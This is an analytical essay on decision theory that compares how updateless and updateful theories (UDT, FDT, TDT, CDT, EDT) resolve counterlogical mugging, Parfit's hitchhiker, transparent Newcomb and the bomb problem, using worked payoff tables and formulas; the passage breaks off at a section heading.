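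| Updateless about observations, uses all it can prove | Pays | Refuses |
| Updateless from a fixed state of ignorance | Pays | Pays |

Knowing that an agent follows "UDT" is therefore not enough to determine its verdict on a digit it can compute. UDT1.0, UDT1.1 and FDT as published in 2017 can each match either of the last two rows, depending on the prior. As with the coin, selecting policies instead of acts makes no difference.

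### The case for a fixed starting state

The main argument for the third agent is that a weaker agent would want to build it. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* describes an AI that can't compute the millionth digit of pi and has to write a program that will face Omega in its place. The program will have all the computing power it needs, and the AI will receive the winnings. The AI only has to decide whether the program should pay when asked, which amounts to accepting or rejecting a bet that wins 10,000 dollars if the digit is odd and loses 100 if it is even. An AI willing to bet on digits of pi would accept, so it would write a program that pays even when the digit's parity is as obvious to the program as 2 + 2 = 4.

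An agent that uses everything it can prove would not write a more powerful copy of itself, because the copy would refuse to pay. With Nesov's payoffs, such an agent gains an average of 4,950 dollars per game while it cannot compute the digits, and nothing once it can.

A commenter on the same post doubted that the argument extends to easy facts. If the "coin" were a statement as simple as 1 ≠ 1, even a causal agent would have worked it out before it could commit to paying. No earlier version of the agent would then have wanted the deal, so it isn't clear that an updateless agent should accept it. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) also considers what the agent can compute, stating that a "stupid" agent that can't compute the result should agree to pay.

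### How much should the agent know at the start?

A fixed starting state can contain too little mathematics as well as too much. The agent needs to understand that Omega's forecast depends on its output, and it has to work this out too. Let *d* be the agent's estimate of how much likelier Omega is to forecast payment if it would pay than if it would refuse. Paying is then better than refusing by 10,000*pd* − 100(1 − *p*) dollars. Suppose that the agent understands Omega before it can compute the digit:

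| Calculation done before the state is fixed | *p* | *d* | Paying minus refusing | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| None | ½ | 0 | −50 | Refuses |
| Enough to understand Omega's forecast | ½ | 1 | 4,950 | Pays |
| Enough to compute the digit as well | 0 | 1 | −100 | Refuses |

The agent pays only if its starting state falls in the middle row. If the digit is so easy that the agent computes it before it understands Omega, there is no such row and it never pays.

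Going back to an earlier state may not be possible in the way the theory requires. Scott Garrabrant raised this problem for logical inductors in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017). A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it runs. It works like a market in which simple programs bet on which statements are true.

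In Garrabrant's example, an agent can take 5 or 10 and knows a bit that a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor forecasts that it would have taken 5 had the bit been 0. The best plan is to take 10 when the bit is 1 and 5 when it is 0. An agent using a logical inductor learns to take 10 in both cases, because when the bit is 1 it can't control what it would have done had the bit been 0, and when the bit is 0 the forecast doesn't affect its reward. Garrabrant compares this to poker, and to people who have no secret but behave so that nobody could tell if they had one.

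A Bayesian agent could solve the problem by returning to its prior and choosing a policy. Garrabrant says that a logical inductor doesn't have such a prior to return to. He tried a related algorithm in *A failed attempt at updatelessness using universal inductors*, but it was updateless only about which logical theory held, not about the results of computations. *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017) offers a substitute for logical updatelessness, but assumes a solution to the problem of logical counterfactuals.

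Demski's *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* (2017) replaces the missing prior with the beliefs of a logical inductor stopped early. The agent uses these early beliefs to choose a policy for using the beliefs it will have after a longer run. In the long run, it pays Omega as long as the digit is too hard for the early stage to compute. Stopping earlier makes the agent pay on easier digits too, but it then relies on cruder beliefs and takes longer to settle on sensible policies. Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because nothing in it determines when to stop.

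*UDT1.01 Logical Inductors and Implicit Beliefs* proposes that the agent refer the question back to its early self, which may think for a time proportional to the question's length. The agent pays if Omega asks about the trillionth digit of pi, because the question is short but the digit takes a lot of computation. It refuses if Omega asks about the third digit, or about whether 206,892,346 is even, because its early self can work out those answers in the time allowed.

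The rule makes the verdict depend on how Omega words her question. If she spelled out "the billionth digit" as 1 + 1 + 1 and so on for several months, the agent would have time to compute the digit and would refuse. The post also leaves technical problems unsolved and accepts that early beliefs about extremely long statements will be "total garbage".

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, also call the starting beliefs of such an agent "terrible", since a logical inductor can believe almost anything early on. They want the agent to act as if it had updated whenever that is to its advantage. Their example is a physical coin of unknown bias. Omega first shows the agent some practice tosses, then asks for 10 dollars on heads and offers 100 on tails.

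If Omega bases her forecast on what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, UDT1.1 uses the tosses to estimate the bias and pays only if the probability of heads is below 10/11. If she instead averages over all the practice tosses the agent might have seen, UDT1.1 pays whatever tosses it saw. The agent therefore uses the evidence only if Omega's forecast takes it into account. Demski and colleagues would like calculations to work the same way, but they don't yet have a satisfactory account of what counts as an "observation" when an agent learns by thinking.

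### Should an agent update on its own calculations?

Martín Soto argues in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that every piece of information presents an agent with a trade-off, because letting its acts depend on the information helps it respond well in some situations but can let others exploit it. Yudkowsky objected in a comment that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then react as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that the agent can learn the information, but replied that its past self must still decide which acts should depend on it, and agents with different priors will decide differently. The agent in counterlogical mugging can safely compute the digit, but its starting beliefs still determine whether it pays.

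Another commenter preferred to update on computations but not on observations, the rule in the second row of the first table. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly. It loses money in counterlogical muggings, but the commenter didn't expect these to be common, and thought the agent could make a binding commitment if they were. Soto answered that the agent would have to choose its commitment before it had thought much about anything. He also doubted that there is a sharp line between learning by calculation and learning by observation. The commenter disagreed, since one can define an agent that keeps its prior over possible worlds but accepts the results of its internal calculations.

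Soto granted that the problem is unlikely to arise in its original form, but thought that equivalent situations might come up when agents bargain.

In *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (2025), Cole Wyeth objects that an agent tied to its old mathematical beliefs may follow a bad strategy forever because it once made a mistake. He reports that updateless theorists disagree about how far back the agent should go, with the strongest view being that it should go back to before its own creation. He suggests an evidential agent that chooses its policies using everything it currently knows. This agent would do well on problems of this kind only if it had anticipated them, so when the coin is a digit, it would pay only if it had adopted a policy of paying before it computed the digit.

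In *Coherent Care*, Demski considers the need for a prior a real drawback of UDT. The description of a decision problem doesn't include one, so whoever applies UDT has to choose it, whereas CDT and EDT need only the agent's beliefs at the moment of choice. He thinks one of the main philosophical questions for UDT's supporters is what this prior should be in real life, including which mathematical truths it should contain.

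## Does the rescued hitchhiker pay?

In Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, a predictor determines what the agent sees, rather than a coin as in counterfactual mugging. An agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops and offers a ride into the city if the agent will then get 1,000 dollars from a cash machine and give it to her. She can't enforce the deal once they arrive, but she is extraordinarily good at detecting lies and leaves the agent behind if she thinks it won't pay. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, she is right 99 per cent of the time, and being left to die counts as a loss of 1,000,000 dollars. The agent decides whether to pay after it has safely reached the city.

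CDT and EDT agents both refuse to pay. Paying can't cause a ride that is already over, and for an agent that knows it is in the city, paying is evidence only that it is 1,000 dollars poorer. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an agent that can foresee this refusal can't honestly promise to pay when it is still in the desert, so the driver nearly always detects the lie and drives away.

Agents that follow UDT1.0, UDT1.1 or FDT as published in 2017 all pay. Comparisons of these theories usually list TDT agents as paying too, which is puzzling because TDT updates on observations. Whether a TDT agent pays depends on how it combines what it has observed with what it supposes.

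The driver decides before the agent does, but her decision still depends on the agent's choice, because the promise is a lie only if the agent's decision procedure returns "refuse" on the input "in the city, asked for the money". Suppose that the agent always promises to pay, and that the driver predicts whether it will actually do so with 99 per cent accuracy, both for agents that would pay and for agents that would refuse. She then rescues 99 per cent of the agents that would pay and 1 per cent of those that would refuse.

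### What paying is worth before the rescue

From the desert, the two dispositions are worth

$$\text{pay: } 0.99(-1{,}000) + 0.01(-1{,}000{,}000) = -10{,}990$$

$$\text{refuse: } 0.99(-1{,}000{,}000) + 0.01(0) = -990{,}000$$

dollars. An updateless agent still uses these figures when it is standing at the cash machine, so it pays. UDT1.0 and the printed FDT formula compare the two outputs directly. UDT1.1 compares policies, but the agent decides about the money on only one input, so the comparison is the same.

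Paying raises the agent's chance of seeing the city at all from 1 per cent to 99 per cent, whereas in counterfactual mugging it changes what happens in worlds where the agent doesn't see tails. Among agents that reach the city, those that refuse to pay are 1,000 dollars better off, but there are far fewer of them.

Paying is worthwhile even if the driver predicts only slightly better than chance. If she is equally accurate about payers and refusers, an updateless agent pays when she is right more than about 50.03 per cent of the time. If she isn't, the agent pays when she rescues payers at least 1.001 times as often as refusers. Yudkowsky and Soares also note that the problem has the same structure as a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, discussed in the next section.

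### Three ways to update

Riceissa lists Parfit's hitchhiker as a problem that separates TDT from EDT, since TDT pays and EDT refuses, and counterfactual mugging as one that separates TDT from UDT. LessWrong's wiki article on TDT also says that TDT pays in the first problem and refuses in the second. It explains the refusal by saying that a timeless agent considers the consequences of its policy only in the "current branch". But if that were the whole explanation, the agent should also refuse to pay the driver, because in its current branch the driver has already taken it to the city and paying only costs it money.

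The explanation is incomplete because "update on the observation and suppose an output" could describe at least three procedures. Their results differ when the observation depends on the output.

The simplest is *holding the observation fixed*. The agent notes that it is in the city, works out what probably brought it there, and keeps all of this unchanged when it compares paying with refusing. It concludes that it will be in the city either way but 1,000 dollars poorer if it pays, so it refuses.

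In *supposing, then conditioning*, the agent starts from its earlier beliefs and supposes an output before taking account of where it is. If it supposes that it refuses, it expects with 99 per cent probability to be left in the desert. Conditioning on being in the city then leaves only the 1 per cent in which the driver misread it. If it supposes that it pays, the same conditioning leads it to conclude that she read it correctly. Its beliefs about the driver therefore depend on which output it supposes, which is not so when it holds the observation fixed. Under either method, though, paying is worth −1,000 dollars and refusing is worth nothing, so the agent refuses.

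*Inferring causes, then supposing* reverses the order. The agent first uses the fact that it is in the city to infer background causes that don't depend on its output, in this case whether the driver read it correctly. It then supposes an output and recomputes everything that depends on that output, including the rescue. If it thinks the driver probably reads people correctly, supposing that it refuses to pay means also supposing that she left it in the desert. So the agent can count dying in the desert as a consequence of refusing, even though it knows it is in the city.

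The table gives the values for an agent that began by thinking it equally likely to pay or refuse:

| Procedure | Suppose it pays | Suppose it refuses | Verdict |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Holding the observation fixed | −1,000 | 0 | Refuses |
| Supposing, then conditioning | −1,000 | 0 | Refuses |
| Inferring causes, then supposing | −10,990 | −990,000 | Pays |

An agent following updateful FDT faces the same choice of procedures, whether it selects acts or policies. A CDT agent does not face this choice, because its physical act comes after the rescue. It treats the rescue as fixed when it compares its options, so it refuses to pay under all three.

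Supposing, then conditioning has a problem when the driver is perfect. If she never errs, an agent that supposes it will refuse has zero probability of reaching the city, so it can't condition on being there, and refusing has no defined value. A rule that drops options without a defined value would leave only paying, so the agent would pay a perfect driver but refuse to pay one who errs once in a billion trips. Holding the observation fixed still gives an answer, but the agent has to imagine that a perfect driver rescued someone who would refuse to pay. Inferring causes, then supposing has neither problem. Unless the agent was certain that it would refuse, it concludes that the driver read it correctly and compares a loss of 1,000 dollars with a loss of 1,000,000.

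### The agent's expectation about itself

The figures in the last row of the table, −10,990 and −990,000, match the ones an updateless agent uses, but only because the rescued agent began with no view about what it would do. In general, what an agent learns from being rescued depends on what it expected itself to do.

Let *q* be the probability that the agent assigned, before the rescue, to its own paying. It can reach the city in two ways. Either it is a payer and the driver read it correctly, or it is a refuser and she misread it. After the rescue, its probability that she read it correctly is

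$$\alpha = \frac{0.99\,q}{0.99\,q + 0.01\,(1-q)}$$

The agent keeps this probability when it supposes an output. If the driver reads it correctly, she rescues it when it would pay and abandons it when it would refuse. If she misreads it, she does the opposite. The two options are therefore worth

$$\text{pay: } -1{,}000\,\alpha - 1{,}000{,}000\,(1-\alpha) \qquad\quad \text{refuse: } -1{,}000{,}000\,\alpha$$

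Paying is better if *α* exceeds about 0.50025, which requires *q* to exceed about 0.01001. So the agent pays unless it began about 99 per cent sure that it would refuse.

| Initial probability of paying | Probability that the driver read it correctly | Suppose it pays | Suppose it refuses | Verdict |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.99 | 0.9999 | −1,102 | −999,898 | Pays |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | −10,990 | −990,000 | Pays |
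| 0.1 | 0.917 | −84,250 | −916,667 | Pays |
| 0.01 | 0.5 | −500,500 | −500,000 | Refuses |
| 0.001 | 0.090 | −909,926 | −90,164 | Refuses |

An agent in the bottom row was nearly certain that it would refuse to pay, so when it finds itself in the city, it concludes that the driver probably misjudged it. It reasons that if it had been a payer, a driver who makes such mistakes would have taken it for a refuser and left it behind. Paying therefore seems to lead to its death, so it refuses, as it expected.

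An agent's expectation about whether it will pay can be self-fulfilling. An agent that is sure it will pay infers that the driver read it correctly, and pays, while one that is sure it will refuse infers that she misread it, and refuses. Neither has a false belief about her, since a refuser that reaches the city did get there by her mistake. An agent that starts somewhere in between and revises *q* to match its own decision will end up at one of these two points, and from most starting values it ends up paying. In the desert, however, being a payer is worth −10,990 dollars and being a refuser is worth −990,000.

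The agent's expectation about whether it will pay matters more when the driver is less reliable. The agent pays when *q* is above roughly the driver's error rate. If she is right only 60 per cent of the time, an agent that thought itself less than 40 per cent likely to pay will refuse. An updateless agent would still pay, whatever it expected of itself, because its expected loss, judged from the desert, is $400,600 if it pays and $600,000 if it refuses.

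The threshold also depends on whether the driver's errors about payers and refusers are linked. The calculation assumes that a driver who misjudges one kind of agent would also misjudge the other. If the errors are instead independent, an agent that infers that she misjudged a refuser learns nothing about how she would have judged a payer, and still expects her to rescue payers 99 per cent of the time. This makes paying look much safer, so the agent pays unless it began about 99.99 per cent sure that it would refuse. Nothing in the story settles which description of her errors is right. Under either one, an agent that is completely certain it will refuse still refuses.

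Yudkowsky and Soares discuss a similar weakness in EDT, using the closed-box version of Newcomb's problem. An evidential agent that is certain it will take both boxes can't condition on taking one, because it gives that act a probability of zero, so it takes both. With sufficiently extreme beliefs about itself, such an agent will do anything. In the hitchhiker problem, an agent that infers causes before supposing can be led to refuse by only 99 per cent confidence. The printed FDT formula avoids both difficulties because it sets the output of the decision procedure directly, without first using the rescue as evidence about the driver, so *q* drops out.

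Yudkowsky and Soares answer an objection about the closed-box problem that also bears on the hitchhiker. The objection is that an FDT agent can be almost certain that it will take one box and that the box is full, so it should reconsider and take both. They reply that when the agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines its decision function giving a different output, and the prediction changes with it. The agent is confident about what the box contains, but it doesn't hold the contents fixed when it compares its options. An agent that infers causes before supposing a different action likewise doesn't hold its arrival in the city fixed when it imagines refusing to pay.

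### Why the coin is different

An agent using the same procedure refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, because the coin is a background cause and stays tails whichever output the agent supposes. The value of *q*, the agent's expectation about itself, makes no difference, because tails is equally likely for payers and refusers, so seeing tails gives the agent no evidence about how well Omega predicts.

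The procedure of inferring causes, then supposing, therefore gives the two verdicts that riceissa and the wiki article attribute to TDT, except when the agent is nearly certain that it will refuse. Agents following the other two updateful procedures refuse in both problems, and agents following the updateless theories pay in both. A blackmail letter discussed in a later section separates the procedures differently.

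### Which procedure does TDT use?

Part of the puzzle comes from notation. Riceissa quotes Hintze's formula for TDT, which weights each outcome by

$$P\big(\mathrm{TDT}(s)=a \;\Box\!\!\rightarrow o_j \;\big|\; s\big)$$

where *s* is the observation and the boxed arrow means "if this were so, that would follow". This is the probability, given what the agent has seen, that a counterfactual is true. The agent updates first and supposes afterwards, as it does when it infers causes and then supposes. It also does so when it holds the observation fixed, and the arrow alone doesn't settle whether the supposition may change the observation.

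The TDT formula given in the first section is Riceissa's rewritten version, which puts the observation and the supposed output side by side after the bar. In Pearl's usual notation, an expression of that form means intervening first and conditioning afterwards. If the formula is read that way, the agent refuses to pay. Riceissa treats the original and rewritten formulas as the same theory in different symbols. The difference between them wouldn't show on most problems, but it can reverse the verdict in the hitchhiker problem. The rewritten formula doesn't settle whether the agent pays either, because nobody has defined its operator.

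Yudkowsky's original account doesn't settle whether the rescued hitchhiker pays. His core decision procedure evaluates expected utility "conditional upon" each output and returns the best one. His main example for it is Newcomb's problem with a closed box, in which the agent sees nothing that depends on its choice. All three updateful procedures take one box in that case, so the example doesn't distinguish them.

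Several of Yudkowsky's remarks fit best with inferring causes, then supposing. He works out what would happen under a different output by "standard methods for computing counterfactuals". In Pearl's framework, the standard method is to use the evidence to update the background variables, set the chosen variable to its new value, and recompute whatever depends on it. For a predictor who makes mistakes, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the forecast and adds a separate error term, which is the kind of background cause the method needs. But he introduces these methods as a way to form beliefs about a problem, and explicitly says that using them doesn't commit anyone to the timeless decision procedure.

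His objections to CDT also count against the alternatives. When the driver predicts perfectly, an agent that holds its rescue fixed imagines a forecast of payment alongside an output of "refuse". This resembles the knowably impossible worlds that he accuses causal agents of imagining. He also wants the theory's advice to stay the same, with rare exceptions, when a probability moves from almost zero to exactly zero. But supposing an output and then conditioning on the rescue gives no answer once the probability is exactly zero.

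Yudkowsky also claims that a timeless agent's predictions are testable, because if it tries a different act "just once for curiosity", it should get the result it predicted for that act. If hitchhikers test this by refusing to pay, the driver abandons 99 per cent of those who start in the desert, which is close to what an agent predicts when it infers causes and then supposes that it refuses. But all those who reach the city keep the 1,000 dollars, as an agent predicts when it holds the observation fixed. The result supports whichever procedure matches the starting point of the count, so the test gives no reason to prefer either.

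### Forgetting the rescue

*Operationalizing FDT* (2026) treats the hitchhiker problem as a question about how to define a supposition. The post draws a graph with an arrow from the node "Does my algorithm pay?" to the node "I am in town". It then defines a "logical do-operator", the counterpart of Pearl's *do* for graphs that contain logical facts. Its payoffs are simpler. Rescue is worth 1,000 units of utility and paying subtracts 1, so an agent that pays gets 999 and one that refuses gets 0.

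For ordinary causal graphs, the post describes two equivalent definitions of *do*. Both cut the arrows that lead into the action node and then condition on the action, but one also discards the values of all nodes downstream of the action. With physical causation this extra step changes nothing, because everything downstream lies in the future and the agent hasn't observed it. In the logical graph, the agent can already have observed "I am in town", even though that node is downstream of its decision. The two definitions then give different answers.

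The post also considers leaving the incoming arrows in place, which gives four versions of the operator:

| | Keep observations of downstream nodes | Forget observations of downstream nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut incoming arrows | Refuses | Pays |
| Leave incoming arrows | Refuses (this version is EDT) | Pays |

The versions on the left can still pay if the agent has made a prior commitment, or acts as though it had. According to the post, an agent without such a commitment must forget that it is in town in order to pay. The post leaves open which of the versions on the right is better, though its final proposal cuts the arrows.

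Cutting the arrows while keeping the observation looks like supposing, then conditioning. Cutting them and forgetting the observation resembles inferring causes, then supposing, except that an agent that forgets the rescue entirely also loses any evidence the rescue gave it about the driver. Its expected values are then −10,990 for paying and −990,000 for refusing, whatever it expected itself to do, so an expectation of refusing no longer confirms itself.

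In the full proposal, the agent never updates on observations, because in some other problems an agent that treats its copies' choices as its own would count the same evidence twice. Forgetting is still needed because the agent does update to some extent on logical arguments, and it may derive facts that depend on its own output. The operator can make the agent forget those facts, so the agent pays the driver without having to be updateless about logic in general. The operator can't do the same for a digit of pi, which doesn't depend on anything the agent decides. According to the post, the agent therefore refuses to pay in the logical version of counterfactual mugging unless a separate commitment to logical updatelessness is added.

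All of this depends on the arrows, and the post states that it has no complete method for drawing them. It suggests guessing a graph intuitively, checking whether the agent's beliefs show the dependence and independence that the graph implies, and revising it if they don't. The check fails when the agent already knows the facts, because beliefs held with certainty show no correlation. The agent could instead use its beliefs from when it was still uncertain, perhaps the earlier beliefs of a logical inductor.

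Alternatively, it could count two facts as dependent if their shortest proofs share steps, which works even if it knows both facts. A commenter objected that this second test would miss cases where one fact makes another less likely, because a proof of one statement never makes another harder to prove.

The direction of the arrow matters as much as its presence. Several graphs can fit the same beliefs but give different results when the agent intervenes. If the arrow ran from "I am in town" to "my algorithm pays", being in town would be upstream of the decision, so the agent would have no reason to forget it and would refuse to pay. The post calls this ambiguity the biggest obstacle to its account, but predicts that realistic graphs will contain enough other variables to show which way the arrow points.

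## What does each theory do after seeing the predictor's choice?

In the hitchhiker problem, the agent learns from its surroundings what the driver predicted. In Transparent Newcomb, which Yudkowsky and Soares credit to Gary Drescher's 2006 book, the agent learns the prediction by looking into the boxes. The problem is the same as Newcomb's, except that both boxes are transparent. The small box holds 1,000 dollars. The predictor put 1,000,000 dollars in the large box only if she predicted that the agent would leave the small box behind *on seeing both boxes full*. She is right 99 per cent of the time. An updateless agent that sees both boxes full takes only the large one.

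Under Drescher's rule, the predictor forecasts only what the agent does on seeing two full boxes. What the agent would do on seeing an empty large box doesn't affect the prediction, so every theory considered here takes both boxes in that case. Schwarz describes the problem more loosely, saying that the demon predicts "one-boxing" without mentioning what the participant sees. He takes FDT to recommend one-boxing even when the large box is empty. FDT doesn't recommend this under Drescher's rule, but it can under a rule that also covers the empty box, which the next section discusses.

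### What leaving the thousand dollars is worth

There are four policies, and UDT1.1 ranks them by their value before the agent looks:

| Both boxes full | Large box empty | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Take one | Take both | 0.99(1,000,000) + 0.01(1,000) | 990,010 |
| Take one | Take one | 0.99(1,000,000) + 0.01(0) | 990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | 0.01(1,001,000) + 0.99(1,000) | 11,000 |
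| Take both | Take one | 0.01(1,001,000) + 0.99(0) | 10,010 |

It chooses the first. UDT1.0 and FDT as published in 2017 get there one observation at a time. Yudkowsky and Soares work through the full-box case for an FDT agent that thinks it would take both boxes with probability *q* if the large one were empty. Taking one box is then worth 990,000 + 10*q* dollars and taking both is worth 10,010 + 990*q*, so the agent takes one box whatever *q* is. (The paper misprints 10,010 as "$110,00".)

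The formula for this example contains "OBS = full", which the general formula leaves out. If the agent conditioned on seeing a full box, it would ignore worlds where the box is empty. But the calculation that follows counts those worlds, so it is updateless despite the extra term. When the agent imagines taking both boxes, it imagines that the large one is probably empty and that its procedure for empty boxes determines what it does.

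CDT and EDT agents who see that the large box is full compare 1,000,000 dollars for taking it alone with 1,001,000 dollars for taking both boxes, so they take both. The predictor foresees this and nearly always leaves the large box empty.

### The hitchhiker with different numbers

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that taking one box here is "precisely equivalent" to paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. The driver provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 once it reaches the city. The predictor does the same if she predicts that the agent will give up $1,000 once it sees that both boxes are full.

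Adding 1,001,000 dollars to every outcome in the hitchhiker problem turns it into transparent Newcomb, if the agent takes both boxes when the large one is empty. For example, being rescued and paying goes from −1,000 to 1,000,000, and being left in the desert goes from −1,000,000 to 1,000. Adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which option is best.

The paper covers only EDT, CDT and FDT, so we have to work out for ourselves what TDT and updateful FDT do, mostly by using the equivalence. An agent that holds the observation fixed takes both boxes, as does one that supposes an output and then conditions. An agent that infers causes and then supposes an output takes one box, unless it began about 99 per cent sure that it would take both.

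Many people nevertheless think that the hitchhiker should pay but that someone who sees two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the framing causes this difference. The story about the boxes emphasizes the unclaimed money, while the hitchhiker's story emphasizes death in the desert and makes refusing to pay a betrayal of someone who saved your life. The formulas include none of these details and give the same verdict in both problems.

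Agents following these theories also differ in how much they would pay to avoid seeing what is in the boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an EDT agent would pay for a blindfold. If it can put one on before the forecast, and the predictor takes this into account, the agent faces the closed-box problem, takes one box and expects 990,000 dollars instead of 11,000. A TDT agent that holds the observation fixed would also want the blindfold, because it too takes one box when the boxes are closed but both when they are open. An updateless agent would value seeing the contents at 10 dollars, because it can then pick up the small box whenever the large one is empty.

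### If the predictor is never wrong

If the predictor is perfect, an agent that would take both boxes on seeing them full never sees them full. The assumption that it sees them full and takes both is therefore contradictory, so anything follows from it. The predictor faces the same problem, because her rule requires her to predict what the agent would do if it saw them full.

This impossibility is separate from the one in logical counterfactuals. Kocurek, in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*, argues that FDT needs mathematically impossible suppositions only when the agent is certain which function represents its decision procedure. Most people are not certain of this, so for them "my decision procedure returns 'both'" can describe a possible world in which they use a different procedure, and FDT still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's original problem.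 But a perfect predictor would have foreseen that procedure's choice too, so someone who would take both boxes still can't be looking at a full one.

Chris Leong's *Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors* (2018) uses Parfit's hitchhiker to discuss the difficulty. One remedy is to give the driver a tiny chance of error. Suppose she draws a number from 1 to 10,000, rescues everyone if it is 1, and otherwise predicts perfectly. Even if she draws 120, we can imagine that she drew 1, so it makes sense to ask what a refuser does in town. Leong objects that an agent may reasonably want to treat a perfect predictor differently from an almost perfect one. He also considers a driver who predicts whether the agent could consistently be in town at all, but finds it unclear what it would mean to commit to refusing in an impossible situation.

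Leong's own solution is to ask how the agent responds to an impossible *input*. In his model, one algorithm turns a series of observations into a label for a situation, such as "in town", and another turns the label into an act. An agent that never pays still returns "don't pay" when given the label "in town", even though it would never receive that label in a consistent world. The driver can predict this response without imagining a contradiction. In an update to the post, Leong says he has realised UDT already does something very similar.

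The same approach works for transparent Newcomb. In Wei Dai's terms, the predictor works out what the program S returns on the input "full". If S returns "both", she leaves the large box empty, and the agent in front of the boxes runs S on "empty". An updateless agent therefore values taking one box on "full" at $1,000,000 and taking both at $1,000.

For updateful agents, perfect accuracy can reverse the verdict:

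| Theory or procedure | Predictor right 99% of the time | Perfect predictor |
|---|---|---|
| UDT1.0, UDT1.1, FDT as printed | One box | One box |
| CDT | Both | Both |
| EDT | Both | One box |
| Holding the observation fixed | Both | Both |
| Supposing, then conditioning | Both | One box |
| Inferring causes, then supposing | One box, unless nearly sure it would take both | One box, unless certain it would take both |

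The verdicts of EDT and "supposing, then conditioning" change because taking both boxes has no defined value once the agent has seen a full box. Refusing to pay a perfect driver likewise has no defined value. The table gives the verdicts for an agent that drops such options.

### The bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019) describes a problem in which the agent sees something unwelcome that it should almost never see if it follows FDT. The agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs 100 dollars. Taking Left is free, but it contains a bomb, and anyone who takes it will burn slowly to death. A long-dead predictor ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying that she predicted Right and put the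 bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, so its choice can't influence anyone else.

According to MacAskill, CDT and EDT take Right and FDT takes Left. He thinks FDT's choice violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, which requires an agent that is certain of each act's outcome to choose the act with the best outcome.

A commenter on MacAskill's post asks what the simulated agent sees. The story leaves this out, and FDT's verdict depends on it. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, the predictor has forecast only what the agent does when Left is safe. An agent that takes Left when it is safe will then see a bomb only if the predictor has erred, and its response to the bomb had no effect on the forecast. In that case, updateless agents take Right, like the other agents.

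The disagreement MacAskill wanted arises only if the predictor forecasts what the agent does when it sees the bomb. *reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* states this condition explicitly in a version called "Bomb\*", which drops the simulation and replaces the 100-dollar fee with a glitter bomb that takes hours to clean up. The calculations below use the forecasting rule from Bomb\* with MacAskill's fee, and assume that the agent takes Left whenever it sees no bomb.

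Let ε be the predictor's error rate, $10^{-24}$, and let *D* be the loss from burning to death, in dollars. Before the agent looks, the two responses to a bomb are worth

$$\text{Left: } -\varepsilon D \qquad\quad \text{Right: } -100\,(1-\varepsilon)$$

If *D* is 1,000,000 dollars, as in the hitchhiker problem, Left costs $10^{-18}$ dollars on average and Right costs almost exactly 100. UDT1.0, UDT1.1 and the printed FDT therefore take Left. They would take Right if death counted as a loss of more than about $10^{26}$ dollars, so an agent for whom burning to death is infinitely bad takes Right under any of these theories. The post on Bomb\* similarly suggests that readers who would not accept the gamble imagine a milder outcome.

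Demski, replying to MacAskill, compares the agent that finds the bomb to a gambler who has lost a bet at a trillion trillion to one. Losing doesn't show that the bet was bad at those odds. He adds that FDT and its rivals differ on what the decision problem includes. If the story said only that Left kills and Right costs a little, the problem would be the same for CDT and EDT but different for FDT, which treats the predictor's accuracy as part of the original problem. In game-theoretic terms, he says, the FDT agent follows the best strategy for the whole game, while the CDT agent plays best from the point it has reached.

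### Why inferring causes doesn't settle on an answer

Two of the updateful procedures avoid the bomb by choosing Right. If the agent holds the observation fixed, Left is worth −1,000,000 dollars and Right is worth −100. If the agent supposes an output and then conditions on the bomb, it gets the same figures, because when it supposes Left, it concludes that the predictor made her one-in-a-trillion-trillion mistake.

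Inferring causes, then supposing works less well. Let *r* be the probability the agent assigned, before seeing the bomb, to taking Right if it saw one. After seeing it, the agent's probability that the predictor read it correctly is

$$\alpha = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,r}{(1-\varepsilon)\,r + \varepsilon\,(1-r)}$$

If the predictor reads the agent correctly, supposing Left means supposing that there is no bomb, so Left is free. If she misreads the agent, it means supposing a bomb and death. Supposing Right, a correct reading means that there is a bomb and the agent pays 100 dollars, while a misreading means that there was no bomb and the agent took Left for free. As in the main hitchhiker calculation, this assumes that the predictor's errors about the two kinds of agent are linked. If α is the probability of a correct reading, Left is worth −1,000,000(1 − α) and Right is worth −100α.

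| Initial probability of taking Right | Probability she read it correctly | Suppose Left | Suppose Right | Choice |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0.99 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | −100 | Left |
| 0.5 | Almost 1 | Almost 0 | −100 | Left |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.9999 | −99.99 | −99.99 | Either |
| $10^{-24}$ | 0.5 | −500,000 | −50 | Right |
| $10^{-30}$ | 0.000001 | −999,999 | −0.0001 | Right |

An agent that is sure it will take Right to avoid the bomb infers that the predictor predicted its choice correctly. It then reasons that she would have placed no bomb for an agent that takes Left, so it decides to take Left. But once it is sure it will take Left, the bomb is evidence that she predicted wrongly. Taking Left means death, so it decides to take Right, and the reasoning starts again.

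In the hitchhiker problem, either expectation confirmed itself. Here, only the one in the middle row is stable. In that row, *r* is about $10^{-20}$ and the options are equally good, so the procedure gives no reason to prefer either. The cycle remains even if the predictor's errors are treated as independent.

TDT therefore doesn't prescribe a single choice here. A TDT agent takes Right if it holds the observation fixed or supposes and then conditions. If it infers causes first, its choice depends on what it expected itself to do and on whether it revises that expectation as it deliberates.

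### If the agent might be the simulation

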